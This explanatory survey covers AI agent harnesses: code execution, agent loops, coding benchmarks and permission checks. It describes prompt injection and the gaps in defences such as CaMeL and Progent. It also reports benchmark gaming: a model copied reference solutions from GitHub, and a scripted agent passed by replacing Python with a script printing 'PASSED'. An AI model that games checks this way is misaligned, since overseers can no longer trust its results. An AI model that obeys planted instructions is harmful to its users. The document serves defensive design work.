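Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* identifies tool descriptions and intermediate results as the two main sources of token use in systems with many tools. Intermediate results can grow quickly. Suppose a shop manager asks which of 20 customers received more than €500 in refunds last quarter. The instructions and tool descriptions take 3,000 tokens, and each customer's refund history takes 2,000.

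If the model fetches one history per turn, each result stays in the context window and the model reads it again on every later turn. After k histories, its input is 3,000 + 2,000k tokens. The model runs 21 times, with k going from 0 to 20, so the total input is:

21 × 3,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 20) = 63,000 + 420,000 = 483,000 tokens

If the model requests all the histories in one turn, it runs only twice, with inputs of 3,000 and 43,000 tokens, for a total of 46,000. With a script, the first input is again 3,000 tokens. The model writes a 300-token script that fetches the histories, adds up the refunds and prints the names over the limit, which take 60 tokens. The second input is 3,360 tokens, and the total is 6,360. (These counts leave out the model's short tool requests.)

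For n histories, the total number of tokens grows with n² when the model reads them one at a time and with n when it reads them all at once. The script's total grows only if its printed answer gets longer. Discounts for repeated input would lower the price of reading the histories one at a time, but they would still fill the context window.

### Measurements from 2026

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared direct tool calls with scripts in a simulated company with 42 tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for describing tools to models and calling them. Three open-weight models each attempted 119 tasks, such as adding up invoices or acting on log entries, and the test software checked the company's final state.

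| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, scripts | Tokens per task, direct calls | Tokens per task, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

The improvement in Gemma's success rate was within the margin of error. The token figures also combine both sources of token use that Anthropic identified, because the models using direct calls read all 42 tool descriptions, while those using scripts searched for the ones they needed. A second comparison comes closer to separating the two sources. In it, a small model first chose a few tools for each task, and the larger model then used either direct calls or scripts. Scripts still used 62 per cent fewer tokens with Qwen and Gemma, and 72 per cent fewer with Nemotron. The tasks came from 21 templates written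 by one researcher, so the exact percentages may not hold at real companies.

Unlike direct calls, scripts require the model to write code before it has seen any results. If it doesn't know whether a function returns a list or a dictionary of named fields, its next line may fail. Rai had added a short description of each tool's return value. Without these descriptions, Gemma's success rate fell from 89.1 to 66.4 per cent and Nemotron's from 55.5 to 16.0, both well below their results with direct calls. Qwen's fell by less than two percentage points. So scripts remove some code for moving data around, but someone still has to document the data's format.

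Patel and colleagues tested 14 commercial models on 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Eleven did at least as well with scripts as with JSON calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2 per cent with JSON to 82.8 per cent with scripts. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break. Scripts also helped with large batches. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 began to miss required calls once a task needed 70 to 72 in parallel, but with a script it made all 100 in the largest test.

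However, that experiment mainly shows that recent models can express the right calls in code. It provides little evidence about moving real data, because its functions only returned their own arguments, and in tasks where one call depended on another, the model worked out the intermediate value itself.

For coding agents, the savings vary. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports that agents that could act only by running code were cheaper in three of four settings, significantly so in two, with no clear difference in pass rates. Running code can also use more tokens. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that when Claude Code was prevented from executing code while repairing programs, it used 56 to 62 per cent fewer tokens and resolved only 1 to 3 percentage points fewer issues. Codex used at most 13 per cent fewer tokens. In repair work, the model runs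 code mostly to check its changes, and the output of those checks goes back into its context window.

### Recursive language models

A script can add up refunds, but it cannot judge which of 1,000 complaint letters sound angry. A model has to read them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the script call a language model for this. The system treats the user's whole prompt as data in a program:

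1. Store the prompt as a variable in a Python session that keeps its variables between steps.
2. Give the main model only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and opening characters.
3. Run the code that the model writes. The code can search the prompt, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece, including inside a loop.
4. Add the code and a shortened version of its output to the main model's context, and return to step 3 until the code sets a variable called `Final`. The value of that variable is the answer.

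The code would loop over all 1,000 complaint letters, ask a model to label each one, and count the labels. Models still read every letter, but no single call has to hold them all, and the calls inside the loop can use a cheaper model. The answer can also be longer than any one model reply, because the code assembles it in a variable.

An earlier form of the idea appears in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), where one interactive session could start another for part of a task, but the two sessions shared no variables. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the name "recursive language model" for a different design, in which the model works through a stack of texts and reads only the top one.

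Zhang and colleagues ran tests on four tasks, with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls made by code. The scores below include results for OpenCode, a coding agent, with the long prompt saved in a file.

| Method | Questions about a code repository | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting lines | Comparing pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
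| CodeAct with model calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The document task contained 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5's context window of 272,000. Moving the prompt out of the window accounts for most of the gain on the first two tasks, and an ordinary coding agent did slightly better than the recursive system on those tasks. Calling the model from inside the code mattered on the other two, where almost every line needs interpretation. The strongest result, on pairs of lines, comes from 20 queries that the researchers wrote themselves.

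On the labelling task, the recursive system cost an average of $0.43 per question, with a standard deviation of $0.85, against $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The median run was cheaper than GPT-5 alone, but a few runs continued for a long time without finding an answer. The researchers list runaway costs from nested calls as an unsolved problem.

Deeper recursion can also multiply mistakes. On the labelling task, the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 48.0 with one level of calls but 26.0 with two. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and at two levels the nested systems made them too. On a separate set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered its maths score from 26.0 to 5.6. Adding hints to the prompts on how to divide up the problems raised the maths score to 32.0.

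### Less conversion code, more exposed state

In the isolated citation program, one line replaces the old graph with a new one. A programmer can add a check there, for example that an update has changed only one citation. Nightjar has no equivalent point, because the model edits the live graph while it works. If the model stops after the first of two related changes, that change stays in place. The program could let the model edit a copy and compare it with the original before accepting it, but it would again need some of the code that shared state had made unnecessary.

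Isolation did not protect the data very well in this example either. The model had to reproduce every citation to change one, so each update put the whole graph at risk, whereas Nightjar's successful update changed only one set. Safety depends on how much of the data a model's output can change and whether code checks the change first. A narrow "add citation" tool would limit the change and check it, but someone has to write a tool for each operation.

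Nightjar's restrictions on the model become weaker once the model can run arbitrary Python. In the update trace, the model used `Exec` to create a variable for its plan that the prompt had never listed as settable. Cheng and colleagues call their safety mechanisms partial and suggest borrowing methods from operating systems research, which has long weighed the protection of separate memory against the overhead of copying data. Their benchmark found few incorrect state operations, but this is only moderately reassuring. Nobody was trying to mislead the model, and many of the far more common reasoning errors could also lead it to write a wrong value into a live object.

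Programmatic tool calling exposes less of the host program, because the script runs in a sandbox and can reach the host only through functions the developer provides. But the script can call those functions many times before the model sees any result. A wrong condition in a refund script could refund all 20 customers, while a model making one call at a time could notice the mistake after the first refund. Tool results also go directly into running code, which *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) identifies as a new route for attacks that ordinary checks on a tool's arguments would miss.

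Giving agents more freedom can still produce better results. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on office work and found that programmatic tool calling used fewer tokens than direct calls and performed about as well or slightly better. Agents with only a command line did better still, at lower cost. The paper recommends the command line where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules limit the agent to approved actions.

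## The agent loop and the code around it

Most agents run in the same simple loop of conventional code, which calls the model, carries out its request and calls it again. The version below uses the limits of 300 steps and $10 that the coding benchmark *CrossSWE* (2026) sets for each run. The comments mark what decides each line.

```
history = [instructions, task]           # code
steps = 0                                # code
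while steps < 300 and cost() < 10:       # code
    prompt = build_input(history)        # code
    reply = call_model(prompt)           # MODEL: what the reply contains
    history.append(reply)                # code
    if reply.tool_call is None:          # MODEL: ends the run by requesting no tool
        return "finished", reply.text    # code
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)   # MODEL: which tool, which arguments
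    history.append(result)               # code
    steps = steps + 1                    # code
return "out of budget"                   # code
```

A support agent handling a refund might go through the loop four times. It looks up the order, reads the refund policy, issues the refund, and then writes to the customer without requesting a tool, which ends the run. The model chooses each action, but the code influences those choices through `build_input`, which selects what the model sees, and `run_tool`, which can refuse a request or shorten its result.

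In this loop, "finished" means only that the model stopped requesting tools, so the refund may still have failed. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends separate names for the ways a run can end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An error or an exhausted budget should never count as success. Before reporting success, the code needs to check the result itself, for example by looking for the refund in the payment records.

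### What eleven coding harnesses contain

*Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares how eleven harnesses, most of them built for programming, handle seven subsystems. The researchers read the source code of one fixed version of each harness, mostly releases from July 2026. For eight of the harnesses, they also compared this code with copies they had kept from April. They did not run the harnesses on a shared set of tasks, so the study does not measure how well the harnesses work.

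Anyone can check ten of the eleven against public code. For Claude Code, the team used an unofficial source snapshot that had circulated publicly since March 2026. The product has changed since then, and the team calls this analysis the least reproducible part of the study.

| Subsystem | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | mini-SWE-agent: one `while` loop | OpenHands: a saved log of every event, with tool calls in parallel |
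| Model integration | mini-SWE-agent: one library call and one prompt template | Hermes: five ways of connecting, with profiles for 29 providers |
| Tools | mini-SWE-agent: a command line | Claude Code: 43 tools |
| Memory and context | mini-SWE-agent: the full history, never shortened | Codex: notes that an agent maintains between sessions |
| Safety and permissions | mini-SWE-agent: cost and step limits | Codex: rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems |
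| Coordination of several agents | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |
| Extensions | mini-SWE-agent: replaceable Python classes | Codex: plugins from a marketplace |

The agent in mini-SWE-agent, a research project from Princeton and Stanford, is about 100 lines of code, while the whole project is roughly 5,000. Codex has about 1.1 million lines, up from 621,000 in April. Much of the code in large harnesses has little to do with choosing the next step. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces.

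None of the eleven runtimes uses a general agent framework, a library such as LangChain or AutoGen that supplies a ready-made loop and tool system. Barbaste and colleagues searched the dependency lists and import statements in about four million lines of code. The closest cases were Aider, which can install a framework to search its own help pages, and OpenCode, which uses an outside library to connect to model providers. The researchers think developers avoid frameworks because frameworks make prompts and failures harder to inspect, a problem Anthropic warned about in 2024, but they interviewed no developers to test this explanation. The finding also depends on the choice of systems, which left out Deep Agents, the harness LangChain uses to sell its framework's strengths.

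The harnesses differ most in what their code does when a model gets stuck.

| Harness | Response to repetition or repeated errors | Limit on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Stops after five identical tool calls; after 30 turns, it also has a model check for loops | 100 turns |
| Hermes | Warns the model after two identical failures; a forced stop after eight exists but is off by default | 90 rounds |
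| OpenCode | Asks the user after three identical calls | None by default |
| mini-SWE-agent | Stops after a set number of malformed replies in a row | Steps, cost and time |
| Pi | None, by design | None |

Hermes also rejects a final answer and runs the loop again if the model has changed code files without fresh evidence that the changes work. Pi leaves almost everything to the model, but it has one unusual safeguard. When a reply hits its length limit, Pi does not run any of the tool calls in it, because a parser may repair the cut-off text into a call that passes schema validation with part of an argument missing.

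### SWE-bench Verified and its defects

Much of the evidence about coding harnesses comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. Annotators chose them from a set of 2,294, leaving out issues that were unclear or had unfair tests. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs the tests from the original fix.

The benchmark no longer separates the strongest models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that frontier systems reached this benchmark's ceiling and that it was hard to rule out contamination, meaning that the models had seen the issues and fixes in training. They also review work on defects in such benchmarks. Some issue texts contain the solution, and some tests accept wrong patches. In the original SWE-bench, the copies of projects given to agents included later changes that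 contained the fix.

Tests can also reject correct work. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions.

The intended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar trouble. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. One frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up once the team blocked GitHub. The grading was also open to tampering, because it ran in the same sandbox the agent had used. A scripted agent got full marks without editing any of the project's source code, by replacing the Python program with a script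 that printed "PASSED". The new version grades each patch in a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in this version, so this benchmark is close to its ceiling too.

These defects make absolute scores hard to interpret, but comparing one model across different harnesses is still informative. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists two such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.8 per cent of the issues with mini-SWE-agent and 63.7 per cent with its vendor's own harness. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74.2 and 76.2 per cent. Dan and colleagues ran models on their repaired benchmark under mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, and each model's scores in its best and worst harness differed by between 0.9 and 7.5 points. For open-weight models, the harness had a larger effect on cost than on accuracy.

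An unsuitable harness can greatly reduce the number of tasks a model completes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested o4-mini on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. At its low reasoning setting, the model resolved 54 per cent with SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and 6 per cent with a general-purpose harness.

Barbaste and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated loop does not predict a better score. Their evidence is weak because they compare scores that developers reported for different models. The same-model comparisons support a narrower conclusion, that a harness has to give the model workable tools and that, for recent models, elaborate code beyond that usually adds a few points at most. Even this conclusion is tentative, because scores near a benchmark's ceiling leave little room for a harness to improve them.

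Researchers often use mini-SWE-agent to compare models. *ProgramBench* (2026) argues that it doesn't favour any model because it has no special tools or prompts. This makes the comparison simple, but it may still favour some models. OpenCode, for example, gives GPT models a different editing tool from the one it gives other models, which suggests that its developers found that models differ in the tools they use well.

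### Fixed steps or the model's choice

Agentless, an early system for repairing software, uses a workflow instead of a loop in which the model chooses actions. The code takes the model through three stages: finding the part of the program to change, writing a repair, and validating it. Barbaste and colleagues note that its developers reported results competitive with agent loops on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

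mini-SWE-agent leaves the order entirely to the model. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) describes one round: the model reasons about its next step, writes one or more shell commands, and receives their output. It can search, edit and test in any order. The code in that experiment mainly carried out the commands and stopped the run after 75 rounds.

Larger projects can combine the two. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the Zig programming language to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. About 50 scripted workflows drove the model. Sumner, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and estimates that a small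 team would have needed a full year for the rewrite. He spent about three hours discussing the work with Claude before any code was written. Willison (2026) also points to trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer tries to find faults in the work.

A port suits scripted steps unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one must do. Within a step, the model still has to work out how to express a piece of Zig in Rust. The project shows that this combination can handle a very large job, but nobody tested whether it beats a single agent that organises the work itself. Anthropic also owns Bun and employs Sumner, as he discloses.

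The main argument for fixed steps is that the model cannot skip one, so validation always happens if it is a stage in the code. The number of model calls is also easier to predict, and engineers can test each stage separately. Each stage can have its own short context. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single agent loop forces different kinds of work into one context, where they compete for space. A single loop also makes it hard to run parts of the job in parallel, or to recover one part after a failure without disturbing the rest.

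The argument for letting the model choose is that designers cannot foresee every case. If the first stage of a strictly fixed pipeline picks the wrong file, the next stage repairs the wrong file. An agent can search again after a test fails, or finish early when the problem is simple.

A good test would use one model with the same tools and tasks, and change only whether code or the model picks the next step. None of the comparisons above does this. Agentless competed with agents built on much older models, and the harness comparisons change tools, prompts and context handling as well as what picks the next step. There is good evidence that recent models can repair software without prescribed steps. Kimi K3 resolved 97.5 per cent of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks with mini-SWE-agent. But this doesn't show that a workflow would have done worse, and it is weak evidence about work without reliable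 tests.

For now, the choice between a workflow and an agent depends more on the task than on benchmark scores. A refund process that must always check the order, the policy and the payment in that sequence should be a workflow. Finding out why a customer's payment disappeared needs an agent, because each result changes where to look next. Macedo similarly recommends building a loop for repeated work only when the result of one round changes the next action. Otherwise, a scheduled prompt is enough.

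### How errors build up over a long run

The 60 per cent chance of completing 50 steps at 99 per cent each assumes that nothing repairs an error along the way. Checks can raise it considerably. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that checks catch and repair, and n the number of steps. Then:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error (e = 0.01) and checks catch and fix 90 per cent of errors (c = 0.9), one step in 1,000 leaves an error behind. A 50-step run then has a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of success. For a 500-step run, the chance of success is about 61 per cent with checks and below 1 per cent without them. Some harnesses build such checks into the loop. Aider, for example, looks for coding errors and failed tests after the model's edits and sends any problems back to the model, up to three times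 by default.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that misunderstands a bug at step 3 may build on the mistake until step 50. Suppose the model never errs on the easiest 90 per cent of tasks but errs at 10 per cent of steps on the rest. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per step, but about 90 per cent of 50-step runs now succeed without any checks, because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

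Clustered errors can make the unchecked result better than the formula predicts, but they can also make checks much less useful. In the same example, checks that catch nine errors in ten on every task raise overall success from 90 to 96 per cent. If the checks catch only half the errors on hard tasks, overall success rises by less than one percentage point. Checks are likely to miss errors in this way when a model reviews its own work, since the misunderstanding that caused an error can also cause the review to miss it.

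Macedo therefore advises using a different model as the judge, if a model has to judge at all, and ranks checks by how little they rely on opinion. Exact tests come first, followed by rules such as a schema, delayed evidence from real use, a model's judgement and a person's approval. Macedo classified 50 loops from a public library by hand. The main check was an exact test or a rule in 70 per cent of them and a model's judgement in 22 per cent. These figures don't measure how well the loops worked.

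Exact tests can also miss errors. Dan and colleagues removed one task because its tests covered only what happens when a new cache fails, so a function that always returned "false" passed. If those tests ran again after every step, they would miss the same error every time, so their misses are not independent either.

### Code, configuration or prose

Every agent loop needs rules for when to run tests, how often to retry, what requires approval and when to stop. Developers can write these rules into the program, put them in a configuration file that the program reads, or explain them to the model in ordinary language. Code enforces the rules in the first two cases, but in the third they work only if the model follows them.

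In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), Pan, Zou and colleagues tested how much of the policy can be written in prose instead of code. They rewrote three code harnesses as short documents that describe the stages of a run, the agents' roles, the retry rules and the conditions for finishing. Tests, parsers and sandboxes stayed in code because their behavior has to be exact. The team recommends instructions with a visible result, such as writing a state file before delegating work, over vague ones such as "be careful".

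The experiment compared each original harness with two uses of the new document. In one, the model received the document as an ordinary prompt. In the other, a main agent interpreted it and started separate agents to do the work. All three versions used GPT-5.4-mini.

| Benchmark | Original code | Prose as a prompt | Prose with interpreter | Length of code and of prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% | 60,100 and 2,900 tokens |
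| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 10,500 and 800 tokens |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 47,500 and 1,400 tokens |

Pan and colleagues conclude that prose can direct real runs with results comparable to code. But the plain prompt scored higher than the interpreted version on all three benchmarks and used fewer model calls. On the two benchmarks where the team reports its measure of checking, the interpreter produced more signs of it, but this did not raise the scores.

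The comparison with the original code is also less favourable to prose than it looks. Both prose versions ran on Codex, one of the largest harnesses in Barbaste's study, and used its loop and tools. The short documents replaced the policy in the old harnesses but still depended on a great deal of code. The command-line harness was also at a disadvantage because an automatic optimiser had developed it for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6.

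Commercial harnesses may be moving some policy the other way, from prompts to configuration. Barbaste and colleagues report this shift after comparing the April and July versions. In their clearest example, Codex's newest prompts dropped a rule against committing code (saving changes to the project's history) in favour of settings. The other examples are weaker. Mistral Vibe deleted its "Never Commit" rule but built its new prompt around a ranking of instructions by priority, which is still prose rather than configuration. OpenHands now explains to the model how to commit.

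Someone can read and change a limit set in configuration without editing the program, and the code will still enforce it. For example, ProgramBench's settings for mini-SWE-agent end any action that takes longer than three minutes and trigger a warning to the model to wrap up when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. In Codex, an organisation can set restrictions that individual users cannot override.

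But configuration can express only choices that a programmer has already provided for. A refund limit of €100 should go in a settings file, because a model might ignore a limit stated in its prompt or interpret it differently after an update. A setting cannot capture how to answer a customer whose complaint is unclear, so that part of the policy has to stay in prose.

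## Permission checks on actions a model chooses

A €100 refund limit written in the model's prompt is only more text that affects the reply, so it makes a larger refund less likely but cannot rule one out. In the harness, the limit is a comparison that runs after the model has replied:

```
if call.name == "issue_refund" and call.amount > 100:
    return "Blocked: refunds above €100 need a manager."
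```

The model can still request €140, but the comparison gives the same result whatever else the model wrote. The check is effective only if every route to the payment system passes through it. An agent that also has a command line and the payment password could issue a refund without calling `issue_refund`.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls instead of the model's reasoning. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and each call has a name and typed arguments that code can compare with a rule.

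### From request to refund

Suppose the model requests a refund of €140 on order 1042. A careful harness takes the request through five stages:

1. **Argument types.** The code checks the request against the tool's schema, as it would any other structured output.
2. **Policy rule.** The code looks up the order and checks that it belongs to this customer, that the customer paid at least €140, and whether the amount exceeds the limit. It takes these facts from the database, because the model could supply a wrong total.
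3. **Approval.** The amount is over €100, so a manager sees the order and the amount and decides. If the manager agrees, the harness runs exactly that request and doesn't ask the model for a new one.
4. **Sandbox.** The refund function runs in a process that can connect to the payment service and nothing else.
5. **Execution.** The function issues the refund. The harness records the result and passes it to the model.

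A run can continue after a blocked request. By default, Progent sends the model the reason it blocked the call and a prompt to try other tools or arguments.

For a narrow function like this one, the policy rule provides most of the protection. It provides less when the model writes a script, because applying the rule then requires predicting from the text what the script will do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) suggests detecting file deletion by searching the code for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but Python has many other ways to delete a file. A sandbox restricts the process however the script is written, but it cannot check the content of permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email will also let the agent email confidential data.

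### Instructions and data in the same text

A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data. If a customer's letter to a shop contains the sentence "refund the shipping costs too", the program stores it as a string and never carries it out. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the letter and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can affect what it generates next. If it looks up a document that contains a line meant for warehouse staff, it may act on that line. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text in a document to redirect a model.

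Developers can train models to resist such text or mark the text off with special characters. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and provide no hard guarantee. Scanning documents for suspicious sentences provides no hard guarantee either, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe scanning as an arms race in which every detector invites a new way around it. They favour using provenance, so that a text's source determines what the text may influence.

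### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design based on provenance. It builds on an arrangement of two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python. It does not see the untrusted data that the tools return.
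2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, it calls a second model. This model reads the document and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values were used to produce other values.
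5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. It allows the call or denies it with a reason.

Nikolaou and colleagues give this short plan as an example:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The text "Meeting at 3pm" is part of the plan, so the interpreter treats it as trusted. The address is untrusted, because the second model extracted it from messages that other people wrote. An instruction hidden in those messages could change the address, but it could not add another tool call. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

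The labels and policies deal with wrong values. One CaMeL policy allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A similar policy for message recipients would block the last line of the plan above, so the user's message would not be sent even if the address were correct.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office software. AgentDojo also has versions of these tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. Tallam and Miller, citing the original research, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67 per cent. Later runs without planted instructions had lower rates. Nikolaou and colleagues' results with Claude Haiku 4.5 add up to 49 completed tasks out of 97. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports 29 out of 97 for an adapted version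 of CaMeL. These totals do not show how much CaMeL itself reduces task completion, because they also depend on how well the model plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues provide a better measure of how much planning without seeing any results lowers performance, because they compared the same models with and without CaMeL and left its policies switched off. On 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. As with scripts that call tools, the team also had to document the format of every tool's output.

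Planning ahead is harder when a task can unfold in many ways. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan has to allow for a cookie banner, a failed click or a browser that is already open. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of frontier models' performance, although it improved the results of some smaller open models. Foerster and colleagues also point out that better planning can't help when a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, because the steps are in untrusted text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

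CaMeL's policies further reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues found that switching the policies on halved CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In Nikolaou and colleagues' run, the policies blocked at least 17 of the 97 tasks even though nobody had planted any instructions.

SecureClaw recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL in 629 attempts. When Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. But the most recent models had little to gain on this test, because even without CaMeL, 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have had some success against every frontier model tested. For the most recent models, the main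 reason to use CaMeL is its guarantee, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The guarantee has gaps where CaMeL's tracking stops. In the test with several agents, all the remaining successful attacks happened because one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending untrusted values through a separate channel, and no attack succeeded after that. On AssetOpsBench, the change lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average. Garby and colleagues also warn that labels are easy to get wrong at the boundary between tracked code and the ordinary code around it.

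### Progent and AgentSpec

Progent leaves the agent's loop unchanged and places a list of rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. In Shi and colleagues' main example, one rule allows a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. The list has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks every email.

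No single policy suits every request, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Conventional code then compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the code applies P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval unless the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A misleading document could therefore cause the model to propose a wider permission, but the model could not grant it.

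With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6 per cent of policy updates widened the permissions and so needed approval. SecureClaw's tests suggest a trade-off between the designs of Progent and CaMeL. Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent.

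AgentSpec's rules have three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a response. One sample rule requires the agent to ask the user to confirm before it transfers money to anyone who is not a verified family member. In a test with simulated household robots, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

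AgentSpec's results for code warrant more caution. The paper reports that the rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe code runs, but its table shows that they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. The higher figure is consistent with the table only if it excludes two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the risk. On inspection, the researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

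### Limits of permission checks

Someone has to write the policies, and the code enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on its policies being correct and complete, and that people can easily make mistakes in them. Wang and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results give little evidence of how well it handles risks that nobody has described. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which caught 87 per cent of risky code in cases the model had not seen but prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios.

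A permitted action can still be wrong. The refund rule will accept €80 for a customer who is owed nothing. Checking one call at a time also misses mistakes that involve a whole run. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. CaMeL cannot naturally express this rule, because no single call breaks it. Some actions contain too little information for any rule to work. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but `click(x, y)` might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

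Approval can catch some of these mistakes if the person reads the request, but Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many prompts start approving them automatically. They suggest letting read-only actions run after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. They don't measure how well this works. Progent's tests give a rough idea of the risk of careless approval. The 1.0 per cent attack success rate comes from a setting that approved every request for wider permissions, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies. Codex can leave approval to a second model, which spares people the prompts but makes the decision depend on a model's judgement again.

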